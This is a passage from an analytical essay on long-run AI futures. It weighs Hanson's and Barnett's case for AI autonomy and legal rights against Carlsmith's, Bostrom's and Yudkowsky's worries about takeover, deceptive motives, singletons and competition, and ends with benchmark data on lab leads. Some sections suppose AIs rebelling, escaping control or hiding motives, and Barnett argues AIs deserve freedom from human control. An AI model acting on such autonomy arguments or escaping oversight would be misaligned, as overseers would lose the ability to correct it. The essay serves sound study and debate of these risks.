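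That works for creatures that speed up along with the world. Biological humans wouldn't, and centuries of AI culture might pass while the people who started it were still debating what they first got wrong. Hanson told Mowshowitz that "we" could adapt to an economy that doubled every year. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominated the economy, which by then might not include any humans.

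### Human jobs and human laws

Hanson regards AIs as descendants rather than invaders because of the work people will build them to do. His essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), in the magazine Quillette, describes a future of "lawful capitalism" in which many organisations supply many AIs. Suppliers test and monitor their AIs because a bad one exposes them to damages and embarrassment. Competition pushes them to make AIs that behave lawfully and give customers what they want. The AIs have to fit into social roles that humans shaped for themselves, so Hanson expects them to think and act roughly like humans. He told Grace that children acquire values in a similar way, by facing pressure to act as if they already had them.

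Hanson expects AI values to drift along with human ones while AIs are a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it. But he thinks much would survive, just as city locations and choices of computer language persist once enough people depend on them. He expects humanity's AI descendants to differ from an alien civilisation's AIs as much as humans differ from those aliens.

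Hanson also denies that kindness is mainly what stops people from robbing and killing one another. Working adults could band together, kill retirees and take their property. He thinks they refrain mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because whoever starts one such revolution may become a target in the next. AIs could have the same reasons to leave humans alone. AIs might still become richer than humans by lawful means, for example by being more patient or more productive. Hanson acknowledges that many critics would find this unacceptable even if AIs earned their position under the rules that people follow now.

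Matthew Barnett extends the argument to AIs with goals that nobody intended. In a 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he says that, more likely than not, no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects an AI with goals of its own to campaign for legal rights instead, then get a job and use its earnings to pursue those goals. He thinks humans would gain from trading with it. Barnett compares such AIs to genetically engineered people, who might be cleverer than everyone else but wouldn't overthrow the government for that reason alone.

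*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) adds that peace depends on how humans treat AIs. If AIs can pursue their goals within the law, they have reason to integrate. If humans treat them purely as tools or slaves, rebellion may be their only way to get what they want. Barnett compares humanity's prospects to those of landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance as a class, though many prospered by investing in the new industries.

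Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that the aristocrats lost ground because other people earned wages. He expects competition to push AIs' wages down to little more than the cost of running them, because anyone could make more copies of an AI. Hanson makes the same forecast and finds it reassuring, because humans would give up very little by setting AIs free. But the forecast weakens Barnett's case for peace, because an AI that can earn only enough to keep running gets almost nothing else from its legal freedom and so has less to lose by rebelling.

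Barnett also argues that solving alignment, or making AIs pursue the goals people intend, wouldn't stop values from drifting. Even if developers could train an AI to pursue a precise goal perfectly, the people and organisations it served would change. Later AIs would also differ from earlier ones, and selection would favour some over others. Preventing alien values in the distant future would therefore require a way to stop drift as well as a way to align the first powerful AIs. Barnett knows of no good way to stop drift, and suspects that a permanent global regime strict enough to do it might be worse than the drift itself.

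### The charge of "othering"

If Hanson is right, it is puzzling that people who accept strange grandchildren fear strange AIs so much. He attributes this fear to "othering", meaning marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. He noticed that people who felt most partial to humans also tended to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, much alike and able to organise a revolt. They wanted much tighter control over AIs than anyone accepts for most humans. He takes this correlation as evidence that partiality drives the other views.

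These views would probably go together even without prejudice. Someone who has concluded that AIs are likely to be deceptive has a good reason to want tight control and to take the humans' side. Hanson allows that the causation can run in both directions, and his conversations can't show which is more common.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), also for Quillette, he calls hostility towards AIs an evolutionary mistake. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and says that most of this has been culture for at least ten thousand years. He says people are now giving AIs tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, music, markets and law, and that AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson thinks AIs will expand into the space of possible minds much as people might settle outer space. He considers a ban on leaving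 Earth, meant to prevent settlers from eventually outnumbering the people who stay. The ban would favour no one's lineage, because no settlers exist yet and anyone's descendants could be among them.

Hanson makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. If descent means passing on DNA, the exception covers nearly everyone in the case of AI, because nobody's biological children will be AIs. The argument must then rest on cultural descent, so it works only if AIs actually adopt human values and don't just learn to display them. Natural selection is also a poor guide to what people should want, since it has presumably favoured a good deal of raiding and conquest.

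*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* is a newer version of the argument, written in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Hanson objects to their argument from the unpredictability of a trained AI's goals. Culture and natural selection also change human descendants unpredictably, he argues, so the same reasoning would show that any changed and more powerful generation will kill everyone else.

The objection succeeds if culture can change people about as freely as training can change AIs, and Hanson thinks the difference is small. But Garfinkel's point about biological biases counts against him, because people in every culture have had the same kind of brain.

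Hanson also thinks training probably allows some predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the human taste for ice cream would have been very hard to foresee. Falk Lieder, commenting on Hanson's post, thought it was predictable, because evolution gave people rough detectors for useful things and a new food can trigger them. Erich Grunewald replied that this explains ice cream much better than it explains poetry, chess or monasticism.

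### What changes if one AI dominates

If one AI came to dominate the world, Hanson's premise about jobs and law would fail, though his premises about the past and his forecast for a world without AI would be unaffected. Customers would have no competitor to switch to, courts couldn't punish an AI that controlled the police, and a later revolution would be unlikely to harm it. Hanson expects people to have a long time to respond to what AIs do and reward the behavior they like, but a dominant AI might no longer need anything people could offer.

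Such an AI might still resemble humans in some ways if it had spent its early years in human jobs. But without rivals, it would escape the competition that Hanson says caused much of the change in human values, and it might keep the same goals for a million years. People who feared that would fear that values will stop changing, which is nearly the opposite of the fear Hanson attributes to them.

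Barnett's argument also depends on rivalry, because an AI that is certain to win has little reason to bother with wages and legal rights. But several powers are not enough if each has fixed its values, because ordinary value change would then stop even if they kept trading.

Some of these outcomes would disappoint Hanson too. Mowshowitz asked him how bad the future would have to be before he wished that nobody had built AI. According to Lantz, Hanson found this hard to judge but said that vast uniformity would be "pretty disappointing". He hopes for a future with many complex, interacting parts, which a single AI might or might not choose to create.

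### Carlsmith on motives and force

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks that Hanson has noticed a real tension but that fear of difference is sometimes justified. If Bob is different because he likes to murder, it is reasonable to worry when he gains power. Carlsmith adds that people like Yudkowsky generally don't mind that AIs run on silicon and are willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. They fear AIs more than future humans because they believe AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments, violate property rights or create a future with almost no value. If that belief is true, their greater fear of AIs isn't arbitrary.

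Hanson denies it partly because AIs will have to fit into the human economy. Carlsmith thinks Hanson concludes too quickly from this that AIs' values will be like human values. An employer can see that an accountant's books balance, but the accountant may be honest, afraid of being fired, or waiting for a chance to steal. Similarly, training that rewards good work may not determine why an AI does it.

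The comparison with children has a related weakness. As a comment under *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, upbringing works on children because of constraints on how human brains grow and learn, which AIs lack. Another comment replies that imitation seems to be working for language models and there is pressure to keep it working.

Barnett wrote in 2024 that he had spent dozens of hours testing OpenAI's model GPT-4, and judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in unusual thought experiments that were almost certainly absent from its training data. He thought it more plausible that this good behaviour had generalised than that GPT-4 was hiding quite different motives. His tests suggest that training can produce moral judgement much like a person's. But GPT-4 had no power over the people testing it, so the tests couldn't show how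 an AI would treat people who no longer had any power over it.

Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that legal and social incentives would still protect humans if AIs had most of the hard power, meaning the ability to use force. Retired people are safe partly because police officers enforce the law on their behalf, and most of those officers expect to be old one day. If the police and the army consisted of AIs, humans would depend on the AIs' reasons for enforcing the law, which would not include expecting to become human.

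Hanson answers, as he did in the foom debate, that AIs would endanger their own property rights by robbing humans. The historical evidence for this is mixed. In the nineteenth century the United States took vast areas of land from Native Americans while its courts kept protecting its own citizens' property. If AIs could distinguish themselves from humans that clearly, they might rob humans without much risk to their own property rights. Hanson and Barnett therefore have good reason to want AIs and humans in the same legal system early on, but the AIs would still decide whether to keep it that way.

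### What the ancient Greeks would think of us

Carlsmith is more worried by the other half of Hanson's argument, about how strange human descendants will become. He considers the related example of the ancient Greeks. People today are glad that the Greeks didn't manage to make everyone after them more Greek, so perhaps people today should leave their own successors equally free.

As Carlsmith explains, this gladness is a poor test because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create someone with different values. If people made some horrible mistake that led to a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had controlled the future more tightly.

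He proposes to ask instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made modern values more Greek. Aristotle believed that some people are slaves by nature. According to one traditional view, he would come to agree that this is wrong if someone explained why. In that case, if Aristotle had prevented the abolition of slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

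Hanson's denial that reason drove the change makes this test harder for him. If reasoning had led people from Greek values to modern ones, we would expect the same reasoning to persuade a thoughtful Greek. If competition, technology and luck caused most of the change, the Greek's agreement would be something of a coincidence. The Greek could still agree, since people can approve of a change that reasoning didn't cause. A Greek who heard that slavery had ended because machines were cheaper might still be persuaded that it was right to end it.

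So the denial alone doesn't show that the Greeks would object. But Carlsmith reads Hanson as also saying that the Greeks would be horrified by modern values even on reflection, and that people today should follow the Greeks' example in deciding how much to control the future. Carlsmith asks why that would be good, since it would mean letting the future fill with values that would horrify people today even on full reflection.

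Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks might be less horrified than Hanson supposes, and Mowshowitz thought that most people from the past would, on reflection, endorse most modern values. He suggested, for example, that worshipping Apollo was partly a transaction, and that a Greek who learned it brought no practical benefit would stop. Hanson replied that people didn't think of marriage, family, war or death that way.

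Nobody can test whether an ancient Greek would approve of modern Athens on reflection, and the result would depend on what counts as reflection. After living there for twenty years, he might approve because of good arguments, or just because he had got used to it. Hanson suggested that people would grow to approve of most strange futures if they had long enough to adapt, but people can get used to something without having good reason to endorse it.

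If the horror would survive reflection, Carlsmith thinks it gives anyone who cares about the future a reason to exert more control over it. They could leave room for moral progress they would endorse, rather than making today's opinions permanent, and they wouldn't have to brainwash anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If someone diverts it towards a button that creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, they haven't brainwashed Sally. Carlsmith concedes that present-day AI training is less innocent, because it doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch, and he remains uncomfortable about controlling the values of future people.

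Hanson could reply that the test has no definite result. In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, he argues that people's values are detailed enough for the situations they typically face but very vague about everything else, so most people would hardly know what to do if given a choice picked at random from all possible choices. Perhaps there is no fact about what a Greek would finally think of a world so unlike Greece. But then we couldn't be reassured by the Greek's approval either. The test also has a definite result in some cases, since a Greek would object to a future with nobody in it without needing much reflection.

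Hanson could instead reject the Greeks' opinion as the standard. The same post, as quoted in *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values*, describes people who see themselves mainly as products of selection, and who treat as an error anything about themselves that won't help their descendants be selected. Greeks who thought this way would care how many descendants they had, not whether those descendants kept slaves. Hanson does seem to give adaptation great weight, since he warns in The Trajectory's interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive* that humanity is losing its ability to adapt. But few people would give up music if they learned that it didn't give them more descendants.

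Hanson also appeals to fairness. He told Grace that descendants should be able to choose what they become, much as people now choose for themselves, and that it would have been bad if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. This argument applies most easily to descendants who already exist, because before then there is no one to treat unfairly.

Hanson's argument about the dangers of control doesn't depend on the Greeks' approval. Places that resist change tend to lose out to places that allow it, so keeping values steady would require some form of global governance, which Hanson thinks would be enormously dangerous. Such a government might also have to stop colonists from leaving for other stars, where it could no longer control them. He fears that civilisation would then stay in the solar system forever and slowly decay. So someone could be horrified by both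 futures and still prefer the one in which values drift.

A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests that civilisation learn to judge which directions of value drift are desirable before allowing much more of it. Civilisation may have a billion years ahead of it, so it could spend more than the next ten on this. Hanson doubts that delay would make much difference in the long run, because people can learn about many things only by doing them. If engineers had spent twenty years thinking about computers before building any, he says, they probably wouldn't have come up with much. Someone would also have to enforce even a temporary delay on every developer, which would require much of the global control that Hanson wants to avoid.

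## The view that competition is worse than a single order

Hanson would rather let values drift than give anyone enough power to stop the drift. Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear competition more. They accept that a bad singleton would be terrible, but they think unrestrained competition could also destroy most of what people care about, and that only some kind of global order could prevent this. They predict which values competition would favour and judge that the result would be bad enough to justify a single order.

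### Why values that cost something lose ground

Suppose two groups of AIs each earn a 5% return on their resources a year. One group reinvests all of it. The other spends a fifth of its return on things it values for their own sake, such as music, parks or the care of people who produce nothing, so it grows by only 4%. The thrifty group starts with 1% of the world's resources and the generous group with 99%.

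After t years, the thrifty group's holdings are (1/99) × (1.05/1.04)^t times the generous group's. The two are equal when (1.05/1.04)^t = 99, which takes about 480 years. After another 480 years, the thrifty group has 99% of the total. If AI raised the return to 50% and both groups kept the same habits, they would grow by 50% and 40%, and the thrifty group would catch up in about 67 years.

The generous group's share of wealth shrinks in this example even though nobody attacks anyone or changes anyone's mind, and even though the group becomes about 150 million times richer over the 480 years. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways for one kind of agent to outcompete another. It can take the other's resources until the other dies out, or it can leave the other alone and grow until the other has only a tiny share of the world. He regards even the milder outcome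 as a disaster, because the fast growers would use up resources that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Someone who cares only whether good lives continue, not how much of the universe they fill, could be much less troubled.

The example also assumes that growth can continue long enough for the difference in growth rates to decide the outcome, which may not be true in a finite world. If resources ran out once the generous group had grown a millionfold, growth would stop after about 350 years, and the thrifty group would have about 23%.

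### What competition might leave behind

Bostrom illustrates the danger with uploads, human minds copied onto computers. An upload might buy arithmetic from a specialist firm instead of doing its own, then do the same with language, and eventually with decisions about its personal life. More efficient rivals would gradually displace uploads that preferred to do these things themselves. The economy might end up as a collection of specialised modules, cleverer and more intricate than anything today, with no conscious being to enjoy its wealth. In a less extreme version, the workers are still conscious but do only dull, repetitive work.

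Whether the unconscious economy is possible depends on whether consciousness makes an intelligence less efficient. If every efficient intelligence turned out to be conscious, competition couldn't remove consciousness. The world of endless drudgery doesn't depend on this, since it requires only that leisure be less productive than work.

Bostrom challenges what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced minds, love and science so far and can be trusted to continue, but he doesn't predict either outcome. He argues that a long record of progress is poor evidence that progress was likely. If life arose on many planets but died out on 99.9% of them before anyone there could think about its history, the survivors on the rest would still look back on such a record.

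Bostrom also thinks the comfort of the past two centuries may be temporary. Incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and the population grew slowly because people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. Selection may already favor people who want more children. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. Without limits on copying, average income would fall to little more than the cost of running a mind.

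Some apparently useless behaviour does survive competition. A peacock's tail is such a burden that only a healthy bird can carry it, so it attracts mates. Art and play might survive among AIs for a similar reason, as signals of ability that are hard to fake. Bostrom is sceptical, partly because many such displays evolved through sexual selection, and minds that copy themselves don't need mates. AIs could also have an auditor inspect their abilities directly, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. And a display can survive without being worth having. For example, at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

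### A race for unclaimed stars

In space, competition might reward only speed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources, and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumed that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony can act on its own. He also assumed that an unclaimed oasis belongs to whoever reaches it first, because property rights would be hard to enforce on ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

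Suppose a colony has saved R resources for launching seeds, each seed costs C, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The expected number of surviving seeds is then

G = R / (C × A).

If G is above 1 at the frontier, a colony can launch its seeds a little earlier, with fewer resources, and still replace itself. Its descendants move ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, when the colonists are moving as fast as they can without dying out. At that point, only one of a frontier colony's seeds survives on average, however many it launches.

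Under these conditions colonists would devote enormous resources to making seeds sturdy. If the risk is the same at every point of the journey, doubling how far a seed can penetrate reduces A to its square root. A trillion plain seeds are therefore only as effective as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. A colony that used its star to build a lasting civilisation would fall behind. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

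This result depends heavily on the absence of coordination. In his later essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the kind of descendants that prevail will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. In the foom debate, Yudkowsky used Hanson's work on colonisation against him, arguing that without a central system of property rights, agents would waste most of the reachable universe on seizing resources, defending them and sending out seeds to seize more.

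Bostrom likewise lists a colonisation race, arms races and harmful evolution among the problems that a singleton could solve. He adds extreme inequality, because people who created a singleton in advance might share its benefits more fairly than a lone winner would.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Competition could also make people lose their influence long before anyone reaches another star. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that humans could lose control of the economy, politics and culture even if every AI did exactly what it was told. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, explained the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin.

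In Duvenaud's account, Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries mainly because they needed them. Countries that educated people and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. If AIs can do all the work and all the fighting more cheaply, governments lose this reason to allow freedom. They may also gain a reason to restrict it, because millions of people without jobs would have time to block roads and demand a larger share of what AIs produce. A government that tolerated this could fall behind one that didn't. Voters could keep electing politicians who promised to keep humans in charge, but those politicians would have no workable way to do it.

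Duvenaud expects most people to live well at first, because AI would make goods and services much cheaper. He sees the danger coming later, when growth makes land or energy scarce again. He imagines his family living comfortably on an acre while the rest of society regards them as "criminally decadent", because the same acre could support millions of virtual beings. He also expects humans to become less tolerant of each other, because if everyone lives on payments from a fixed fund, each group has a reason to argue that other people's ways of life deserve less.

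Duvenaud acknowledges that the economic part of this argument is uncertain. He has no decisive reason to think that humans couldn't keep a small share of the machine economy's income forever, and if that economy were thousands of times larger than today's, a small share could be a fortune.

The argument's support for a singleton is also less clear than it first appears. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so it could treat unproductive citizens well without losing ground to them. But if AIs ran its economy and its police, it wouldn't need those citizens either, and nothing would force it to be kind. A single order helps only if it is built to care about humans, or to keep answering to them, before it stops needing them.

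### When competition is neutral between goals

The selection argument works only if agents with different values behave differently while they compete, but capable, far-sighted agents might behave alike. An AI that wants galaxies full of music and an AI that wants galaxies full of paperclips both have reason to gather resources quickly, defend themselves and expand before others do. Yudkowsky had given Hanson a similar answer about risky bets, saying that creatures with many different final goals would bet alike. In the two-group example, the generous AIs could stop spending until the race ended. They would then also grow by 5% and keep their 99% share of resources. If AIs with any goals can compete equally well, competition does not favour particular values.

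Space colonisation may suit this strategy. A colonising probe needs a large store of information anyway, and instructions to build something worthwhile after the race would add very little. If they slowed the probe by one part in a billion, for example, it would be ten light years behind after travelling ten billion light years. That is about the distance between neighbouring stars, and it could easily matter less than luck. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

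Competition is neutral in this way only under some demanding conditions:

- The agents must be patient. A group that cares much more about the next century than about later ones will spend early and fall behind.
- The race must end, and those who stop competing must be able to keep what they have. If defence always requires every available resource, nobody ever gets to the music.
- The agents' goals must survive the wait, which depends on how well AIs can keep their values fixed.
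- Developers must be able to give AIs any goal equally well. If it is easier to train an AI to make money than to act justly, people who insist on justice will deploy their AIs later.
- The goals must be ones that can wait.

The last condition excludes many of the values people hold most firmly. Someone who opposes slavery can't keep slaves for five hundred years to stay competitive and then free them. Living people need food and shelter throughout the competition. So the reply works well for goals about how the universe should eventually look, but badly for rules about how to behave or for the welfare of beings who already exist.

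Even if every condition held, the competitors would have to behave alike until the competition ended. Bostrom notes that groups that expected to lose might give up the activities they value before they had fallen behind. Many different values would then survive, but nobody would be free to live by them.

He also considers whether people who want conscious, playful beings to survive could pay for them with their own money. They might lose that money, because more productive agents could rob them or influence governments to pass unfair laws. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might want such beings to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each might leave the funding to the others.

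War among AIs wouldn't necessarily wipe out the playful ones, since there is no reason to expect the playful and the purely productive to fight on opposite sides. If AIs could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some playful ones might negotiate a place in the winning coalition and be safe forever. But a coalition with no rivals and permanent rules would be a kind of singleton, which Bostrom would prefer to reach without a war.

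### Many societies under one constitution

According to Bostrom, people could stop harmful evolution either by preventing agents that care only about growth from arising or by changing which agents succeed. He thinks prevention alone would fail. Careful checking could stop copying errors, but agents could still become ruthless as they learned, enhanced themselves or combined with others. Stopping all of this might require a society in which nobody was allowed to experiment. Some people alive now would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

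He therefore proposes changing the rewards. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep their leisure and consciousness. This would do less harm than a ban, because people could still outsource the tasks where outsourcing helped most. But a state whose tax slowed its AIs' growth from 5% to 4% would, like the generous group in the earlier example, be overtaken by its rivals. The policy would last only if it applied everywhere, so Bostrom concludes that it requires a singleton.

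Such a singleton could contain many societies, including some that cared only about growth, as long as they didn't threaten the others. It could permit experiments because it could still intervene later. To keep control over great distances, it could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to any descendants. It could also postpone colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably.

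Yudkowsky proposed something similar as a fallback in case no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over. Uploads could set up what he called a constitutional operating system, with a majority vote controlling its "root account", the account with full power over a computer. Elsewhere he suggested a threshold of 80%. The system would stop its members' descendants from racing to burn up the universe, and would stop a sadist from torturing a septillion (10^24) captive minds on private computers around an obscure star. Yudkowsky pointed out that any future that successfully bans slavery or child abuse needs some way to stop agents from doing certain things with their own computing power.

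Even people who want many value systems to survive usually want some prohibitions to apply everywhere. They might hope that neighbours would enforce these prohibitions, for example by jointly threatening the sadist. But the neighbours would need to know what was happening inside the sadist's computers, and those who spent resources on enforcement would grow more slowly than those who didn't. If they solved both problems with a permanent and universal agreement, the result would count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

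Majority control has its own problem when voters can copy themselves. Suppose each mind has one vote, and a group with 1% of the votes doubles in number every year while everyone else stays the same. The group would have half the votes in less than seven years and 80% in less than nine. The constitution would then reward fast copying, which it was supposed to restrain. To prevent this, it would have to limit copying or give votes on some other basis, and whoever wrote that rule would strongly influence which values won.

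### Failure, corruption and war

With only one order, one failure can ruin everything. Bostrom describes this as having all the eggs in one basket. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) likewise argues that under a single dominant AI, the whole future would depend on whether its goals were good for humanity.

Dividing power makes total ruin less likely, but it doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming permanently bad. A single world government then has a 10% chance of ruining the whole world. If ten equal powers each run that risk independently, the chance that all of them go bad is one in ten billion, but on average a tenth of the world is still ruined. The average improves only if good powers rescue or reform bad ones more often than bad powers conquer good ones.

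For this reason, the more serious objection may be that a singleton leaves no outside society to rescue its people or serve as a model. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it. People in a badly run region could then see how others lived, and perhaps join them. But if the central authority itself went bad, no society inside it would be strong enough to replace it, since a singleton can by definition prevent any threat to its supremacy.

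Power might also corrupt whoever controls the single order. If a group controls it, the struggle to lead that group becomes the most important contest in the world. A democratic majority can make terrible mistakes too. A defender of a single order can reply that corruption by power is a weakness that evolved in humans and that an AI need not share it. That may be true of a well-designed AI, but its designers would be human, and they would have to refuse the chance to give themselves control of it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon are centralised. In the favourable ones, companies work closely with a government or are taken over by it, and in the unfavourable ones, an AI escapes control. Neither kind starts with a constitution that the people who will live under it have agreed to.

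The attempt to build a single order could itself start a war. *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) argues that an AI singleton might end war, or might set off a catastrophic one between those who have it and those who don't. Hanson told Yudkowsky that it wasn't obvious people should reject a singleton if they could choose what sort to have, but that he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force could do great harm when its opponents are powerful, and adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes do harm too. His argument is about what could control evolution in the long run. He treats the choice of policies now as a separate question, because a singleton that removed some risks might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

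### Miller's case for keeping power divided

The computer scientist Mark Miller regards such a regime as the greatest danger. He debated Yudkowsky in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, arguing for decentralising power and preserving human institutions as AI develops. Yudkowsky wanted an international treaty to ban everyone from building superintelligence. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025), Miller replied that such a pause would make a superintelligent singleton more likely.

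A ban could have that effect in at least two ways. A secret project that broke it would face fewer rivals than in an open race. And an authority strong enough to inspect every large computer on Earth would already have some of the powers of a singleton. But a ban that worked would prevent a superintelligent singleton while it lasted, and states have inspected one another's nuclear weapons without forming a world government. Whether Miller is right depends on how easily someone could cheat and how much power the inspectors would need.

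Miller doesn't think spreading power around is enough. On another podcast from the Foresight Institute, he compared the solution to the separation of powers, in which institutions check one another. He also says in Foresight Institute's *Mark S. Miller* that even if nobody knows how to align an advanced AI, people know something useful about aligning organisations with their goals.

Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, develops this programme more fully, drawing on a book she wrote with Miller and Christine Peterson. She starts from the fact that people disagree about what future they want, and that some future AIs may want things that seem very strange to humans. People usually agree to an exchange only if they expect to benefit, so voluntary exchanges tend to make some people better off and nobody worse off. She therefore hopes to extend voluntary cooperation to AIs and protect it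 with secure computers and with monitoring systems in which many parties check on one another. She also warns against giving any state a greater capacity for violence without checks and balances.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, calls it very optimistic about how cooperative AIs will be. But even perfect cooperation wouldn't stop selection. In the example of the two groups, the generous group's share would still fall from 99% to 1% even if every exchange were voluntary and both groups became richer every year. Someone who judges a change only by whether it makes anyone worse off would not object, but Bostrom would see a great loss because he counts the worthwhile lives that the resources could have supported.

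Miller's checks and balances may be closer to Yudkowsky's constitution than the argument over singletons suggests. The separation of powers normally operates inside a state that is supreme in its own territory, and Bostrom counts a democratic world republic or a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. The remaining dispute is whether there should be a highest authority at all, since someone could capture it. Miller's institutions might not be able to restrain a determined race for growth without such an authority, but if there were one, they would have to prevent its capture for as long as it existed.

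Supporters of a singleton can also argue that it is easier to undo than competition, which matters because people may well be wrong about which values should shape the future. If a singleton turned out to be a bad idea, it could dissolve itself, whereas nobody could recall colonists who were copying themselves across the galaxy at close to the speed of light. This is a good reason for a well-run singleton to delay colonisation while people think. But a singleton that could dissolve itself might not be willing to, and those that most needed to end would be the least likely to agree. Even a good singleton would have a reason to stay, because dissolving while rival powers could still race for unclaimed resources could start the race it was created to prevent.

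## Can one developer gain a decisive lead?

Some developer will always be ahead of the others. How much its lead matters depends on the ratio of its ability to a rival's, 2^(L/d), where L is again the lead and d is the time ability takes to double. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is about 1.8 times as able. If ability doubles every week, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as able.

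The formula also implies that a developer must be about 6.6 doublings ahead of its rival to be 100 times as able. That is a lead of about two years if ability doubles every 3.6 months, but less than seven weeks if it doubles every week.

If the growth rate keeps rising, a lead can become decisive even if it stays the same length in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this with two economies whose size follows E(t) = e^(t^n), where n is greater than 1. If n = 2 and one economy stays one unit of time ahead, it is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, or about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

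Even a large lead in AI capability wouldn't guarantee dominance. At market exchange rates, the American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States from attacking it. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what the leader can do with it, such as whether it can find all of a rival's missile submarines, and scores on tests of AI models don't measure that.

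### How close the leaders are

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one scale. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the new model led by roughly four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the index with Fable 5.2.

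Google has also nearly caught up after falling behind. Its best score in early September was 157. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by late October, three points behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. At the usual rate of progress, that gap is about two and a half months.

Small gaps between companies' model scores may not mean much. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164, while Mantell and Stewart gave them 169 and 166. A model's score can therefore vary between sources by about as much as it differs from a competitor's.

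Which company leads also depends on the subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If a company is going to use its AI to extend its lead, skill at building AI matters more than skill at law or finance, so the company with the best overall score may not be the most likely to gain a decisive lead.

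The testing organisation METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

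The rate of doubling is more reliable than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The uncertainty can be even larger for a single model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An estimate this uncertain can't show whether one company is 1.8 times ahead of another.

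A doubled time horizon doesn't mean doubled ability either, so the ratio of 1.8 is best read as a comparison of task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

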